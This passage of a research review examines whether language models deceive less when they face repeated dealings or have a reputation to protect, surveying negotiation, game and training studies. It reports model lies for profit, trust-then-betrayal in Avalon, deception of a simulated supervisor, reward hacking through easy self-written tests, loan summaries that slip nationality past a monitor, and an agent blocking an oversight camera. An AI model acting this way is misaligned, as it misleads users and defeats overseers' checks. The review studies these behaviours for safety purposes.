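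They also introduced a measure called belief misalignment. It starts from a list of facts, such as five features of the house. A language model estimates what the listener believes about each fact before and after the conversation, and the score rises as those beliefs move away from the truth. A seller who misleads with true statements can therefore score as badly as one who lies. The measure correlated with human ratings of deception at 0.79, compared with 0.67 for a count of deceptive turns.

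Ordinary training had mixed effects on this measure. In the house task, the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.67, compared with 0.20 for the base model. In the nutrition-advice task, the tuned version scored 0.33 and the base model 0.52. Instruction tuning usually includes training from human feedback on single replies, so the pattern fits the idea that such training makes models more deceptive when deception helps them succeed. But instruction tuning also changes much else, and the base model may mislead less in the house task simply because it is worse at selling.

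Abdulhai and colleagues then trained a base model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the house task with several rewards. They used KTO, which learns from examples labeled good or bad, and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Model | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Instruction-tuned version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| KTO, rewarded for the task only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
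| KTO, rewarded for honesty only | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| KTO, rewarded for both | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| PPO, rewarded for honesty only | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The headline 77.6 percent reduction in deception compares the PPO model with the instruction-tuned one. Compared with the base model that training started from, the reduction is about 74 percent, which is still large. The PPO model did worse at the task, scoring 0.40 instead of 0.52. Greater honesty may not be the cause, since the model trained with KTO for the task alone also scored 0.40.

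That same row is a poor test of whether outcome rewards lead to deception. Misalignment barely changed, but the training also failed to make the model better at its task, so there was no improvement that deception could have produced. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) suggests one way this kind of training can fail. In its conversations, an untrained model reached the outcome the company preferred only 10 percent of the time, and the outcome that was owed 49 percent of the time. Training that rewarded the company's preferred outcome would have few successes to reinforce, so finding no increase in deception wouldn't show that the incentive was harmless.

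Asking for honesty in the prompt was less reliable than rewarding it. With instructions to be truthful, the 70-billion-parameter Llama's misalignment score on the house task rose from 0.67 to 0.75, while the score for Google's Gemma 2 fell from 0.48 to 0.33.

A penalty for falsehoods can also be too blunt. Liao, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Conversational AI for Positive-sum Retailing under Falsehood Control*, trained a model to sell apples, bananas and oranges. A simple detector flagged false claims that one fruit was the best or worst. In 423 test dialogues, it flagged 18 falsehoods from human sellers and 32 from a model trained only to imitate people. After reinforcement learning with a penalty for such claims, the detector never found more than one.

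The seller had achieved this mostly by not calling any fruit the best, even when one was. Such a seller gives buyers no false information, but also less true information. Two gentler versions of the penalty gave unstable results. The seller was silent at some points in training and made false claims again at others.

### Is the missing future to blame?

In these experiments, training on outcomes often lowered honesty, but that doesn't show that the absence of later dealings was the cause. In the haggling study, neither the untrained model nor the trained one had any memory of earlier negotiations or expectation of later ones. The study therefore can't show how the same training would have affected honesty if later negotiations had been included.

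Instructions to maximize profit are another possible cause, but they explain the haggling results poorly. The prompts never told the models to maximize profit, although they described characters with commercial motives, such as a vendor who wants to make "a modest profit". More importantly, the prompts were the same before and after training, so they could explain why the models scored so low to begin with, but not by themselves why Qwen3-8B became less honest. Instructions are much harder to rule out as the cause in the bidding experiment, where the prompt made winning the only goal and the bidders rewrote their own prompts.

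Gullible partners probably matter more, since most of these models trained with partners that couldn't check their claims or didn't learn from experience. A partner that caught lies during the conversation would make lying less profitable even if the two never met again. Training can also adapt a model to the partners it trains with. When Tabacof and Joglekar raised the learning rate tenfold for their smallest seller, it scored 0.175 higher against a new buyer from the same model family as its training partners than against a buyer from another family. The gap was at most 0.079 for the other versions of that seller.

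The models may also have lied because their rewards didn't favor truth. Abdulhai and colleagues reduced deception sharply without giving the model any future dealings, so honesty doesn't require them. But the lack of future dealings may still have contributed to the lying. Lying can hurt the speaker because a grader penalizes it or because a partner remembers it, and the profit-only rewards included neither consequence. Reducing deception with one doesn't show that the other would have failed.

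Separating these causes would require training the same model on the same task with and without later consequences, and measuring its honesty each time. No published study appears to have done this with models that talk. Garcia Segura and colleagues extended the reward over several episodes, but their players only chose moves.

The fruit seller comes closest. Liao and colleagues defined its standard goal as profit plus the buyer's satisfaction, because a satisfied buyer might become a regular. They counted falsehoods at ten points during reinforcement learning toward this goal without the falsehood penalty, and detected between 6 and 41 each time. Nine of the ten counts were below the starting model's 32. They also trained a seller for profit alone, but compared only its sales, not its falsehoods, so we can't tell whether valuing the buyer's return explains the lower counts. Satisfaction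 is also an imperfect substitute for future dealings, because the seller gets credit for it immediately, whether or not the buyer would later discover a lie.

A proper test could use the earlier example of ten meetings with one buyer, training one copy of the seller on each meeting's profit and another on the total. If the second copy made fewer false claims about its goods, especially at the early meetings, the difference would be due to the first copy's scores leaving out later profits. Repeating both runs with a buyer who never discovers lies would check whether training on the total changes how often the seller lies even when lying can't hurt later sales.

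## Do language models lie less when they will meet the same partner again?

A model that learned from human writing might be more honest when it has a reputation to protect, even if no reward in training depended on its reputation. Researchers could test this by giving the same model the same task with and without later meetings with the same partner, and counting its false statements in each case.

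No study has directly tested whether language models lie less when they will meet the same partner again. The closest one compared single and repeated encounters, but it measured cooperation, not deception. The studies that measured deception had no matching single encounter for comparison. The evidence so far suggests that many models cooperate more with a partner they will meet again, but it doesn't show that they lie less.

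### Lying when it can pay

A future penalty can deter a model from lying only if incentives affect its honesty. *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025) tested whether they do, using eight models that are now old. In each game, the model picked one of two options and sent a message to the other player, who then picked. Their interests were opposed, so a misleading message could benefit the model. The prompts didn't ask for deception. In a second version, the other player had already picked, so the message couldn't affect the outcome.

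The models misstated their choice in 217 of 1,152 games where a lie could work and in 50 of 1,152 where it couldn't. None of the eight models lied more when lying was useless. But incentives explain only part of this behavior, because the models also misstated their choice 172 times in a game where both players did best by coordinating. Every game ended after one exchange, so the results show that the models respond to a gain within the conversation, but not whether a later loss would matter.

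### Cooperation with and without a future

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared how language models play when they meet once and when they meet repeatedly. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, played the prisoner's dilemma and three other games in which each player gains by exploiting the others but all do better by cooperating. Each model had instructions to maximize its own points. In the repeated games, each round had an 80 percent chance of being followed by another, so players didn't know which round would be the last. They could see what had happened in the previous three rounds.

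The table puts all the games on one scale, where 0 is the payoff if everyone cheats and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

| Setting | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| One meeting | 0.07 |
| Same partner every round | 0.59 |
| New partner every round, with the partner's record | 0.32 |
| The same, plus the records of the partner's earlier partners | 0.23 |

In single encounters, nearly all the models cheated, and only the older GPT-4o often cooperated. Keeping the same partner helped a lot, and a public record helped less. Average payoffs were higher still when players could hand their decision to a mediator whose rule everyone knew (0.70) or sign contracts to pay each other for particular moves (0.80).

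The models cheated 80 to 100 percent of the time against partners who had cheated in the previous round, as a concern for reputation would require. Strangely, though, they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record.

It is also unclear whether the models weighed the future as the theory describes. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, changing the chance of another round from 70 to 90 percent made little difference. This is a weak test, because cheating a cooperator gains 1 point once, while losing the partner's cooperation for good loses 1 point in every later round. Cooperating can therefore earn at least as many points as cheating whenever the chance of another round is at least 50 percent, as it was in both cases. Testing a 30 percent chance would have been more informative. With changing partners, the models cooperated more when another round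 was less likely, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which users keep switching to the models that earn more. In single encounters, this switching lowered the average payoff from 0.07 to 0.02. When partners stayed together, it raised the average from 0.59 to 0.99, because models that cooperated with each other earned more than the rest.

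Players in the repeated games chose moves and sent no messages, so they could not lie. Cooperation is also a poor measure of honesty. The Llama agents that announced they would order the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one were cooperating, even though they almost never did what they announced.

### Ten rounds of announcements

That example comes from *When Agents Lie*, where Shi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama-4-Maverick in six games. In the main version, five agents running the same model played together for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the group and then chose its actual move. Afterward all five saw every announcement, move and payoff, so the detection probability, *q*, was 1. They also rated how much they trusted one another, and these ratings fed into the next round's plans.

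Most broken announcements were planned. Across all the games and models, the private plan had already paired one announcement with a different move in about 79 percent of cases. For GPT-5.2, the share was close to 100 percent in the restaurant game but only 4.5 percent in a game where one person must volunteer or everyone suffers. The private plan is also text that the model generates, so it may not reveal what produced the choice.

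How often a model broke its announcements depended heavily on the game. Claude's rate ranged from 0 to 61.9 percent across games, GPT-5.2's from 15.3 to 96.7 percent, and Llama's from 10.1 to 98.6 percent, so a single honesty score cannot describe any of them. The paper gives a range of 0 to 98.6 percent "for the same model", but by its own figures the 0 is Claude's and the 98.6 is Llama's.

The next table shows how the rates changed over time. In the restaurant game, each agent earns 2 if everyone orders the expensive dish and 3 if everyone orders the cheap one. In the public fund game, each earns 5 if nobody contributes and 7.5 if everyone contributes everything.

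| Model and game | Announcements broken, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 10 | Average payoff, round 1 → 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, restaurant | 100% | 6% | 21% | 2.00 → 2.00 |
| GPT-5.2, restaurant | 90% | 97% | 92% | 2.00 → 2.00 |
| Claude, public fund | 100% | 17% | 8% | 5.00 → 6.07 |
| GPT-5.2, public fund | 97% | 62% | 5% | 5.12 → 5.03 |
| GPT-5.2, volunteering | 10% | 19% | 33% | −0.12 → −1.53 |
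| All 18 combinations | 70% | 50% | 44% | |

On average, these agents were least honest at the start, when concern for reputation should make an agent most honest. One likely reason is that they didn't yet know they would need a good reputation, because the first-round prompts didn't mention later rounds and no prompt gave the number of rounds.

For the same reason, the first round can serve as a rough one-meeting baseline. The fall from 70 to 50 percent may not be due only to meeting the same partners again, because by the second round the agents had also seen how the first one turned out. The payoffs suggest that this mattered a great deal. Claude's payoff in the restaurant game stayed at 2, the amount each agent earns when everyone orders the expensive dish. The agents had mostly stopped announcing the cheap dish and now truthfully said they would order the expensive one. GPT-5.2 likewise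 became truthful about contributing almost nothing to the public fund. A lie that nobody believes gains nothing, so an agent may drop it without caring about future trust.

Claude's behavior in the public fund game is the best candidate for a reputation effect. Its agents went back on fewer of their announcements and contributed more, and their average trust in one another rose from 1.0 to 4.2 on a five-point scale. Separating the effect of reputation from learning about the game would still require a version with new partners each round.

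Even certain detection doesn't deter lying if the liar's partner keeps cooperating. When Shi and colleagues put one Llama agent among four GPT-5.2 agents in the restaurant game, the GPT agents deceived the group 79 percent of the time. The Llama agent saw each broken announcement, but its payoff averaged 0.82 per round, compared with 2.37 for the others, and the gap lasted for all ten rounds.

In a companion study, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had nine models play the same six games for a single round. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6 percent of scenarios, compared with an average of about 49 percent over ten rounds in the repeated study. This difference is weak evidence about the effect of repetition, because the two studies have no model in common and the researchers assigned the announcements in the single-round study. A model that departs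 from an announcement it didn't write is hardly breaking its word, which may also be why most of the models' reasoning in that study showed no awareness of breaking a promise.

### Keeping a record of who told the truth

In these games the agents had to judge for themselves whom to trust. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which agents sometimes received information about their neighbors' honesty. Twenty agents running GPT-5 mini managed industry and armies that used up a shared natural resource, and they could attack their neighbors. Each could declare whom it would attack next. In some runs the prompt told agents that they were allowed to lie, and in some it included a summary of how often each neighbor's past declarations had matched its actions. The game ended after 40 turns, or earlier if the resource ran out or only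 one agent was left.

With the summaries, the share of the resource left at the end rose from 40 to 54 percent when agents did not have permission to lie, and the share of agents surviving rose from 26 to 32 percent. When agents had permission to lie, the summaries raised the share of the resource left from 46 to 61 percent and the share of agents surviving from 40 to 47 percent.

Permission to lie also improved survival, so these figures are not evidence of greater honesty. Bhandary and colleagues report that agents made false declarations even without permission, and that permission mainly led to more bluffing and diversion. They also found less lying when agents could see how much of the resource remained, a change unrelated to any agent's record. Every run involved repeated play, so there were no single encounters for comparison.

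*Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026) studied reputations that agents formed on their own. Agents running GPT-5.1 played Avalon, a party game in which a "good" majority tries to complete missions while a secret "evil" minority tries to sabotage them. After each game, the agents learned everyone's role and wrote notes about one another that they could consult in later games.

The notes affected whom they trusted. In the last 30 games of a 50-game series, the two players with the best reputations got 46 percent more places on mission teams than the two with the worst. Yet Ellawela assigned the roles at random before each game, so a player's honesty in one game did not indicate which side it would be on in the next. One agent pointed this out, warning that relying on past games could be a trap if a trusted player was now evil. The others' trust resembles the mistake receivers made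 in the Paris experiment when they relied on a sender's clean record.

Some evil players also behaved like the enemy in Sobel's model, who tells the truth until a lie would gain more. They let early missions succeed to win trust, then sabotaged later ones. This happened in 27 of 76 five-player games when the language model did little reasoning before each decision, and in 9 of 12 when it did more. The second group is small, but the difference suggests that a model that thinks further ahead may use a continuing relationship to prepare a better-timed betrayal. A game has at most five missions, so the players can anticipate the end.

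Ellawela also ran 60 games with memory and 60 without, which is close to comparing repeated meetings with single ones. The evil side won 40 of the games with memory and 48 of those without, a difference that could be due to chance. The prompts instructed evil players to deceive, and Ellawela didn't measure how often they lied, so the games can't show whether memory made anyone more truthful.

### One supervisor, fourteen tasks

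*LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulates a working relationship, which is closer to the situations in which people worry about their reputation. A model acts as a consultant to a startup and completes 14 tasks, each building on earlier ones, from estimating the size of the market to planning the launch. Random events add pressure, such as the loss of all the survey data the consultant is supposed to analyze. A second model plays a supervisor who remembers earlier work and updates a trust score after each attempt. After the project, a third model checks the entire history for deception.

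Xu and colleagues tested 11 models this way. The models varied widely in how often they deceived the supervisor, and deception rose when events put more pressure on them. The supervisor's trust fell as deception continued. Some models built one misstatement on another. The supervisor could discover lies during the project by noticing that new work contradicted old work. A continuing relationship with someone who remembers evidently did not keep these models honest.

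However, the relationship gave them only a weak reason to be honest. A task counts as complete once the supervisor's satisfaction with the work is high enough, and trust is scored separately. A consultant could therefore lose the supervisor's trust and still finish the project, whereas a human client might cancel the contract.

Xu and colleagues also report that models which looked honest in short tests could be substantially deceptive in this longer one. This doesn't show that a longer relationship causes deception, because the short tests used different tasks, and a long project also creates more mistakes to hide and more earlier statements to stay consistent with. Giving the same model one of the 14 tasks under a supervisor it would never deal with again would help separate these effects.

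### What a lie earns in one negotiation

The temptation to lie is easier to measure than the effect of the future. The negotiations in *PieArena* lasted up to six rounds and had no sequel, so a negotiator had nothing to lose afterward. The researchers analyzed 3,270 deals covering several terms, such as salary and start date, in which both sides did better than by walking away. They asked how each side's share of the joint gain varied with two scores:

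- The *lie rate* is the number of lies per message. A judge model counted them by checking each side's statements against the private instructions both sides had received.
- The *reputation score* is another judge model's estimate of how suitable a negotiator would be for repeat business. It averages ratings for integrity, reliability, reciprocity, collaboration and conduct, and runs from 0 to 1.

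| Difference between the two sides | Change in share of the gain, per full unit | Change for a typical difference |
|---|---|---|
| Lie rate | +3.23 percentage points for one more lie per message | +1.86 points for 0.575 more lies per message |
| Reputation score | −22.79 points for the whole scale, from 0 to 1 | −1.77 points for a score 0.078 higher |

For differences of typical size, the two effects are about equal in size. If a deal creates a joint gain of $10,000, the side that lies more can expect about $186 extra, and the side with the better reputation can expect about $177 less. The reputation figure looks far larger in the middle column only because that column shows the effect of a full-unit difference, and no two negotiators were nearly that far apart.

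These correlations don't show that lying won the money. The analysis controlled for the models and the scenario, but a negotiator who pushes hard may lie more and also get more. Such a negotiator may also look less collaborative without saying anything false. Leaving out failed negotiations could make lying look more profitable than it was, because the figures exclude lies that drove the other side away. The judges are also imperfect. On a sample of 96 negotiations, their scores correlated with those of two human readers at 0.76 for lies and 0.73 for reputation.

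The negotiators never saw the reputation scores, and no later partner acted on them. The study therefore estimates the immediate gain from a lie but not any later loss. We can compare the two by assuming that the gain of 3.23 points is real, that an honest negotiator gets half of each deal, and that a discovered liar loses the partner for good. If every lie is discovered, honesty is the better strategy as long as there is at least a 6 percent chance of another deal of the same size after each one. If only one lie in ten is discovered, the chance has to be about 39 percent.

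## Could models be given a reputation to protect, and would that be safe?

Developers can make a model's lies count against it later in several ways. They can add up its rewards over repeated dealings, let people rate its advice after seeing the consequences, train it to account for its partners' reactions, or attach a public record to it once it is in use. Some of these methods have worked in small experiments, but a model with a reputation to protect might learn to manage that reputation rather than tell the truth.

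### Adding up several conversations

In the earlier example, scoring ten meetings together made honesty the better policy for a seller whose buyer remembered his lies. But trainers must then run ten conversations to get one score, and the score doesn't show which conversations raised or lowered it.

Suppose the seller's first item is bad, and the buyer has a one-in-four chance of discovering a lie about it. If he is honest from then on, lying gains him 4 now but costs him 4.5 in later sales on average, so he should admit the defect. But his total also depends on how many of the next nine items are good and whether the buyer catches him, so trainers would need roughly 2,000 ten-meeting runs that begin with the lie, and another 2,000 that begin with the admission, to be fairly sure that honesty paid better. If they scored only the first meeting, a single comparison would show the lie earning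 4 more.

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, reduce this noise by playing each game several times with the same random events. For the seller, using the same ten items in both kinds of run would cut the runs needed from about 2,000 of each kind to about 1,100. Piche and colleagues still considered existing negotiation games too long to train on affordably, so they designed a shorter one called Trust-and-Split.

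In each round, two players divide ten coins. Each player privately gets a rock-paper-scissors hand, and the player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, while the other values it at 1. The players exchange messages and then simultaneously claim a number of coins. Before the next round, both see the hands and the claims, so each can tell whether the other lied about their hand. If they tell the truth and the player who values the coins more takes them all, each averages 50 per round. If both always claim all the coins, each averages 27.5.

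Piche and colleagues had several language models play many rounds against copies of themselves and rewarded each player for its own total. All the models became greedy. The two players told each other the truth about their hands but then both claimed all the coins, so their honesty made no difference.

The results were worse for honesty when Piche and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, against a larger one that didn't learn. The small model sometimes claimed that its losing hand was the winning one, so the larger model should ask for less. The larger model, running with little reasoning, accepted this. Their paper includes examples of these lies but no count. Rewarding a model over many rounds evidently doesn't teach it honesty if its partner doesn't respond to lies.

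### Rating advice after the purchase

A less demanding approach still rates each conversation alone but delays the rating. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise shoppers choosing among three products. The chatbot could see each product's features, while the shopper had to ask about them. In ordinary training, a simulated shopper rated the conversation as soon as it ended. In hindsight simulation, the shopper rated it only after a language model had simulated what happened following the purchase decision, such as whether a television bought for its 8K resolution really had it.

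Liang and colleagues gave each shopper a score of −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product. Paying more than necessary for a suitable product lowered the score. The table shows results for one model with simulated shoppers and for another with 200 human participants.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
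|---|---|---|
| Simulated shoppers: satisfaction, from −1 to 1 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| Simulated shoppers: benefit | −0.71 | 0.18 |
| People: satisfaction before learning the outcome, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| People: satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| People: benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| People: regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

An average benefit of −0.71 means that at least 71 percent of the simulated shoppers bought something unsuitable. They were almost perfectly satisfied with the advice, but would have been better off buying nothing. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings said that two of three products had 8K resolution when neither did, while the one trained with hindsight said that none of the three had it.

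The chatbot's description of the product doesn't affect the simulated outcome, so exaggeration can't make the outcome look better. The simulation also doesn't have to be very accurate. When Liang and colleagues simulated outcomes with the small model they were training instead of a large model, the average benefit fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

This study comes close to the missing test of whether leaving out later consequences makes models lie. Both kinds of training used the same model and task, and only the timing of the rating differed. But Liang and colleagues mainly measured how well shoppers did, and didn't count the chatbots' false statements.

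Rating a chatbot in hindsight also penalizes only the lies that the outcome reveals. In the experiment with people, participants who bought nothing learned nothing more, so a chatbot could have wrongly told them that no product suited them without lowering its rating. Liang and colleagues add that a simple simulation may not be enough when advice has complicated long-term effects.

### Counting the partner's reaction

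Opponent shaping refers to learning methods that take into account how a partner will adapt. The best known is LOLA, which Foerster and colleagues used to get two simple learners to cooperate. But LOLA requires knowing how the partner learns, and the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for large language models.

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a cheaper method, which Piche and colleagues adapted to language models. Ordinary training reinforces the learner's action in round *t* in proportion to how far it beats the baseline, an amount called the advantage, *A*₁(*t*). The new rule replaces this with

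*A*₁(*t*) + *w* *A*₂(*t*) × the sum of δ^(*t* − *k*) *A*₁(*k*) over all earlier rounds *k*.

*A*₂(*t*) is the partner's advantage, and *w* is its weight. If the learner has done better than expected in recent rounds, the sum is positive and training favors actions that help the partner, while if it has done worse, training favors actions that hurt the partner. The learner therefore comes to reward good treatment and punish bad treatment.

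In Trust-and-Split, models trained this way averaged 41.6 per round with copies of themselves. They held up fairly well against greedy players, earning 26.2 to their opponents' 30.0, while models that always cooperated earned 17.5 to their opponents' 50.6. When Piche and colleagues trained an ordinary learner against a fixed copy of a model trained this way, it came to cooperate, because that earned it the most.

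They measured earnings and not honesty, but the earnings imply that many messages were informative. A player can't tell from its own hand who values the coins more, so a pair that learned nothing from each other's messages would average 27.5 each. An average of 41.6 is about 63 percent of the way from 27.5 to the maximum of 50.

The method isn't yet reliable. Two of eight training runs still produced greedy players, and a model from another family, Olmo, began producing malformed text. Training also requires access to the partner's rewards, which a rival company probably wouldn't share. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) addresses this problem with an agent that learns only from its own reward and builds a model of its opponent.

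Cooperation may not even need a special learning rule. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas, half against another learner and half against a fixed strategy chosen at random. The networks had to work out what kind of partner they faced, so they learned to adapt during the game, which made them exploitable. When two such networks tried to exploit each other, each pushed the other toward cooperating. When the researchers told the networks who their partners were, the networks went back to cheating each other. The networks sent no messages in these games, so the study can't show whether the same training would make a speaker honest.

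Allowing for a partner's reactions can also serve exploitation, as it did in the experiment by Garcia Segura and colleagues.

### Names and records for deployed agents

Developers could give each deployed agent a lasting name and let its partners rate it, instead of changing the training. Agents that lied would then lose business, as dishonest sellers do on eBay, and a model that could read its own ratings might take them into account.

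A record only works if an agent can't easily abandon it. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, found that much cooperation can survive easy name changes if newcomers accept poor treatment at first. But honest newcomers have to accept it too.

Software makes this harder, because one operator can create thousands of names. The operator could easily get around a rule that distrusted new names by registering names early and leaving them unused until they looked established.

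Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a proposed standard for agent registries on public blockchains, shows how these problems arise in practice. It has separate registries for identities, ratings and independent checks of an agent's work. According to *AgentValve* (2026), the registries have been live on Ethereum's main network since January 2026. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* reports about 200,000 registered agents and 194,000 ratings across more than 23 blockchains.

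These ratings are weak evidence of good conduct. On the three blockchains that *AgentValve* discusses, more than 98 percent of ratings include neither proof of payment nor a link to a task, and one perfect rating is enough to lift a typical rated agent's score above 90, a level that a buyer might reasonably require. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) estimates that faking such a rating costs between $0.0027 and $0.055. The rules forbid owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can do so from another account. The study found widespread manipulation by people posing as many reviewers, and one reviewer had rated the same agent 1,181 times.

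Other projects focus on identity. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in November that it was taking in the Agent Name Service, which builds on the domain names and certificates that websites already use. The service's page, *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, describes its specifications as drafts. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) presents another framework, and Constantin's *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity* (2026) reports that Cerf, one of the internet's founders, has joined a third project. Knowing who runs an agent makes it harder for the operator to escape a bad record, but it doesn't show whether the agent tells the truth.

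An agent's reputation may not even show which model it is using. In the *ERC-8004* discussion forum, a developer objected that an agent's registered identity doesn't include the language model behind it. An operator could therefore build a good record with an honest model and then replace it with another. The record would then give buyers little evidence of how the agent behaves now.

### Many copies under one name

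A popular model may hold thousands of conversations at once, and users may judge all the copies together. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1996) analyzes groups whose members' records are only partly visible, so outsiders judge each member partly by the group's past. A member then has less control over how others treat it, and the group's bad reputation can outlast the conduct that caused it. A new version of a chatbot may likewise inherit distrust from the previous version and have less to gain by being honest.

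Suppose a hundred copies of the seller share one record, and a discovered lie costs the group 18 in later sales, spread evenly across the copies. The copy that lied gains 4 and loses only 0.18. If developers score each copy on its own sales, lying still raises that copy's score, even though the group loses far more than the liar gains.

Unlike the members of a human group, these copies all follow one policy. Developers could score each lie by how much it damages trust in the whole group, so that lying would no longer raise a copy's score. Sharing a name also helps buyers learn faster, because each buyer's experience is evidence about the policy that every other buyer will face. But developers would have to estimate the damage from each lie, and they could count only the lies that someone discovered.

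### Honesty as an investment

Even a reliable record gives a model a reason to be honest only while honesty benefits it. A model trained to value its reputation could learn to build trust by being honest, then exploit that trust by lying when the stakes are high enough, as the enemy does in Sobel's model.

This is worrying because people give more important work to an assistant with a good record. A model might be honest through a thousand small tasks and so be trusted with one where it could gain more by lying than by keeping its reputation. The receivers in the Paris experiment were too trusting in this situation. A model that expected its developer to replace it soon would also have little reason to protect its reputation, like the seller at his last meeting.

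A reputation can also give a model reasons to hide evidence. A seller rewarded over ten meetings benefits from lies that the buyer won't discover until after the tenth. He could also gain by discouraging her from inspecting the goods or by persuading her that an honest rival had lied.

There is little direct evidence that language models build up trust in order to betray it later. The Avalon players who let early missions succeed and sabotaged later ones behaved similarly, but their instructions told them to deceive. The experiments with repeated rewards described above were too short, and varied the stakes too little, to show whether a model would build up trust for years and then betray it.

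### The safety case for short horizons

Some safety researchers would therefore rather keep a model's incentives short-term. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses plans in which an early step looks harmless but prepares a later step that earns an undeserved reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning can reward such a plan even if no human understands it. The paper's method, also called MONA, scores each step separately, so a step gains nothing from the rewards that follow it. To keep the model useful over longer tasks, an overseer adds a score for how helpful the step seems likely to be later, without seeing what actually happens.

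They compared MONA with ordinary training in three experiments:

- In a programming task, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program itself. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but very easy to pass. It scored well on its own tests and badly on hidden ones. The MONA model earned less reward in training but did better on the hidden tests.
- In a loan task, a model summarized an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used only the summary to accept or reject the loan. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. Ordinary training produced summaries that hid the nationality in their tone, and a monitor didn't notice. The MONA model's decisions did not depend on nationality.
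- In a simple grid world, a program earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the game after the first box. With a long horizon, the program blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes. With the shortest horizon, it pushed in one.

The loan task most closely resembles a sender deceiving a receiver. For one Welsh applicant whose expenses nearly equaled her income, the summary included the phrase "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only her nationality to English, the summary included the phrase "very little disposable income" instead. The model had learned to slant its first message so that its second step would make the more profitable decision. Scoring the two steps separately removed this incentive.

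Farquhar and colleagues also argue against hindsight ratings. In a variant of the loan task, they scored each summary by the decision that a fixed copy of the model then made. The hidden nationality reappeared in the summaries, because a slanted summary still led to a more profitable decision. The same could happen to a chatbot rated in hindsight if it learned to steer people toward choices that look good afterward but aren't. The risk seems small for the television shopper, since a description can't change whether the television has 8K resolution. It is larger for advice about a career or a business, where the available signs of success may be unreliable.

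However, short horizons don't discourage lies that are rewarded within one step, such as a seller calling a bad item good, and MONA by itself doesn't address them. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, giving the example of a chatbot that tells users what they want to hear. They also expect MONA models to miss some good strategies that their overseers don't understand. In January 2025, they didn't recommend the method for existing systems and presented it as preparation for much more capable ones.

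In the ten-meeting example, a seller who lies at the first meeting loses 4.5 in later trade on average. An overseer who recognized the lie could predict that loss and subtract 4.5 from the seller's score immediately. Honesty would then score higher than lying within a single meeting, and trainers wouldn't need thousands of ten-meeting runs to discover its advantage. But an overseer who can recognize a lie could also subtract more than the trade it would lose.

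### Penalizing the lie itself

Direct penalties for false statements, like those that reduced deception in the study by Abdulhai and colleagues, avoid several weaknesses of reputation. The table compares the expected loss from a lie that gains the seller 4. In the first row, the seller's score covers ten meetings with a buyer who usually discovers one lie in four. In the second, a grader catches half of all lies and subtracts 10 for each one caught.

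| What makes lying costly | Lie at the first meeting | Lie at the last meeting | Lie at the first meeting that the buyer can never discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost trade | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Grader's penalty | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The penalty outweighs the gain from lying in every case, but lost trade outweighs it only in the first. A grader with access to the private facts can catch lies that the buyer never could. Developers can also raise the penalty when the stakes are higher.

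Its main weakness is the grader. If the grader misses a certain kind of lie, training will favor that kind. If it is too strict, a model may stop making useful statements, as the fruit seller did. Hindsight ratings can help by exposing harmful advice even when nobody can say which sentence was false.

A model must also stay honest when no grader is present. Liang and colleagues report some encouraging results, though their training rewarded good outcomes rather than truthfulness itself. They trained a model only on shopping conversations and tested it on unrelated tasks designed to reveal invented facts. Its average score rose from 0.44 to 0.50 after training with hindsight ratings and fell slightly, to 0.43, after training with immediate ones. This suggests that honesty learned in one setting can carry over to others, but the tests didn't offer the model a reward for lying.

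Developers could combine these methods by attaching the public record to the company and training the model with short horizons and penalties for lying. The company would then have a reason to find and correct its model's lies, while the model would have no reputation of its own to exploit. The company would still face the same temptations as any seller with a good reputation, and customers could punish it only for the lies they discovered.
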